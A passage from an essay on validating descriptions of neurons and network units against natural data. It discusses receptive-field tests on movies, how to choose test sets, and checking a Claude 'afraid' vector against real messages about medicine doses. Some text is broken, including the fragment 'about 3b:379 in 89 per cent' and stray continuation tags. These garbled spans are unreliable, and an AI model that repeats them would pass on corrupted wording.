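| Large OFF | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Receptive fields estimated from noise lost only 0.02 to 0.08 when tested on movies. This is encouraging for artificial stimuli, but the test was easier than it looks because Vystrčilová and colleagues refitted the timing of the response and its final nonlinear step to the movies. Coarse changes in brightness also account for most of what happens in a movie, so a receptive field can predict responses to movies well and still be wrong about fine detail, where the two sets of estimates differed most.

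The same check is easier to interpret on a network. Recording noise keeps even a perfect model of a neuron from reaching a correlation of 1 with the recorded responses. A network unit has no recording noise, so any prediction error comes from the description of the unit or from the measurement of the photographs.

The choice of test images matters as much as it did for the hand labels. On a random sample, predicting zero for every patch would be right about 3b:379 in 89 per cent of cases. Testing only on patches that activate the unit strongly would be no better, since it can't reveal false alarms. Gondur and colleagues found that a model of a V4 neuron predicted responses to new photographs less well when trained only on the neuron's preferred images than when trained on both preferred and anti-preferred images. A good test set covers the unit's whole range of activation, with a random sample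 alongside it to show how common each level is.

A poor score on natural data doesn't always refute the synthetic result, because the situation that tests it may be rare in that data. This was true for the singular unit in the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied. A fair comparison would have used real sentences in which a singular subject is followed by a plural noun.

Researchers could use ordinary text to run the same test on features in current language models. In Claude, the "afraid" vector's activation rose with the dose in a template about Tylenol. A researcher could collect real messages that mention amounts of medicine, ask pharmacists to rate the danger in each without seeing the activations, and use the template's curve to predict the vector's activation. Messages about large but harmless doses would be especially useful, because a vector that only tracks the size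 of the number would have a high activation on them despite the lack of danger.
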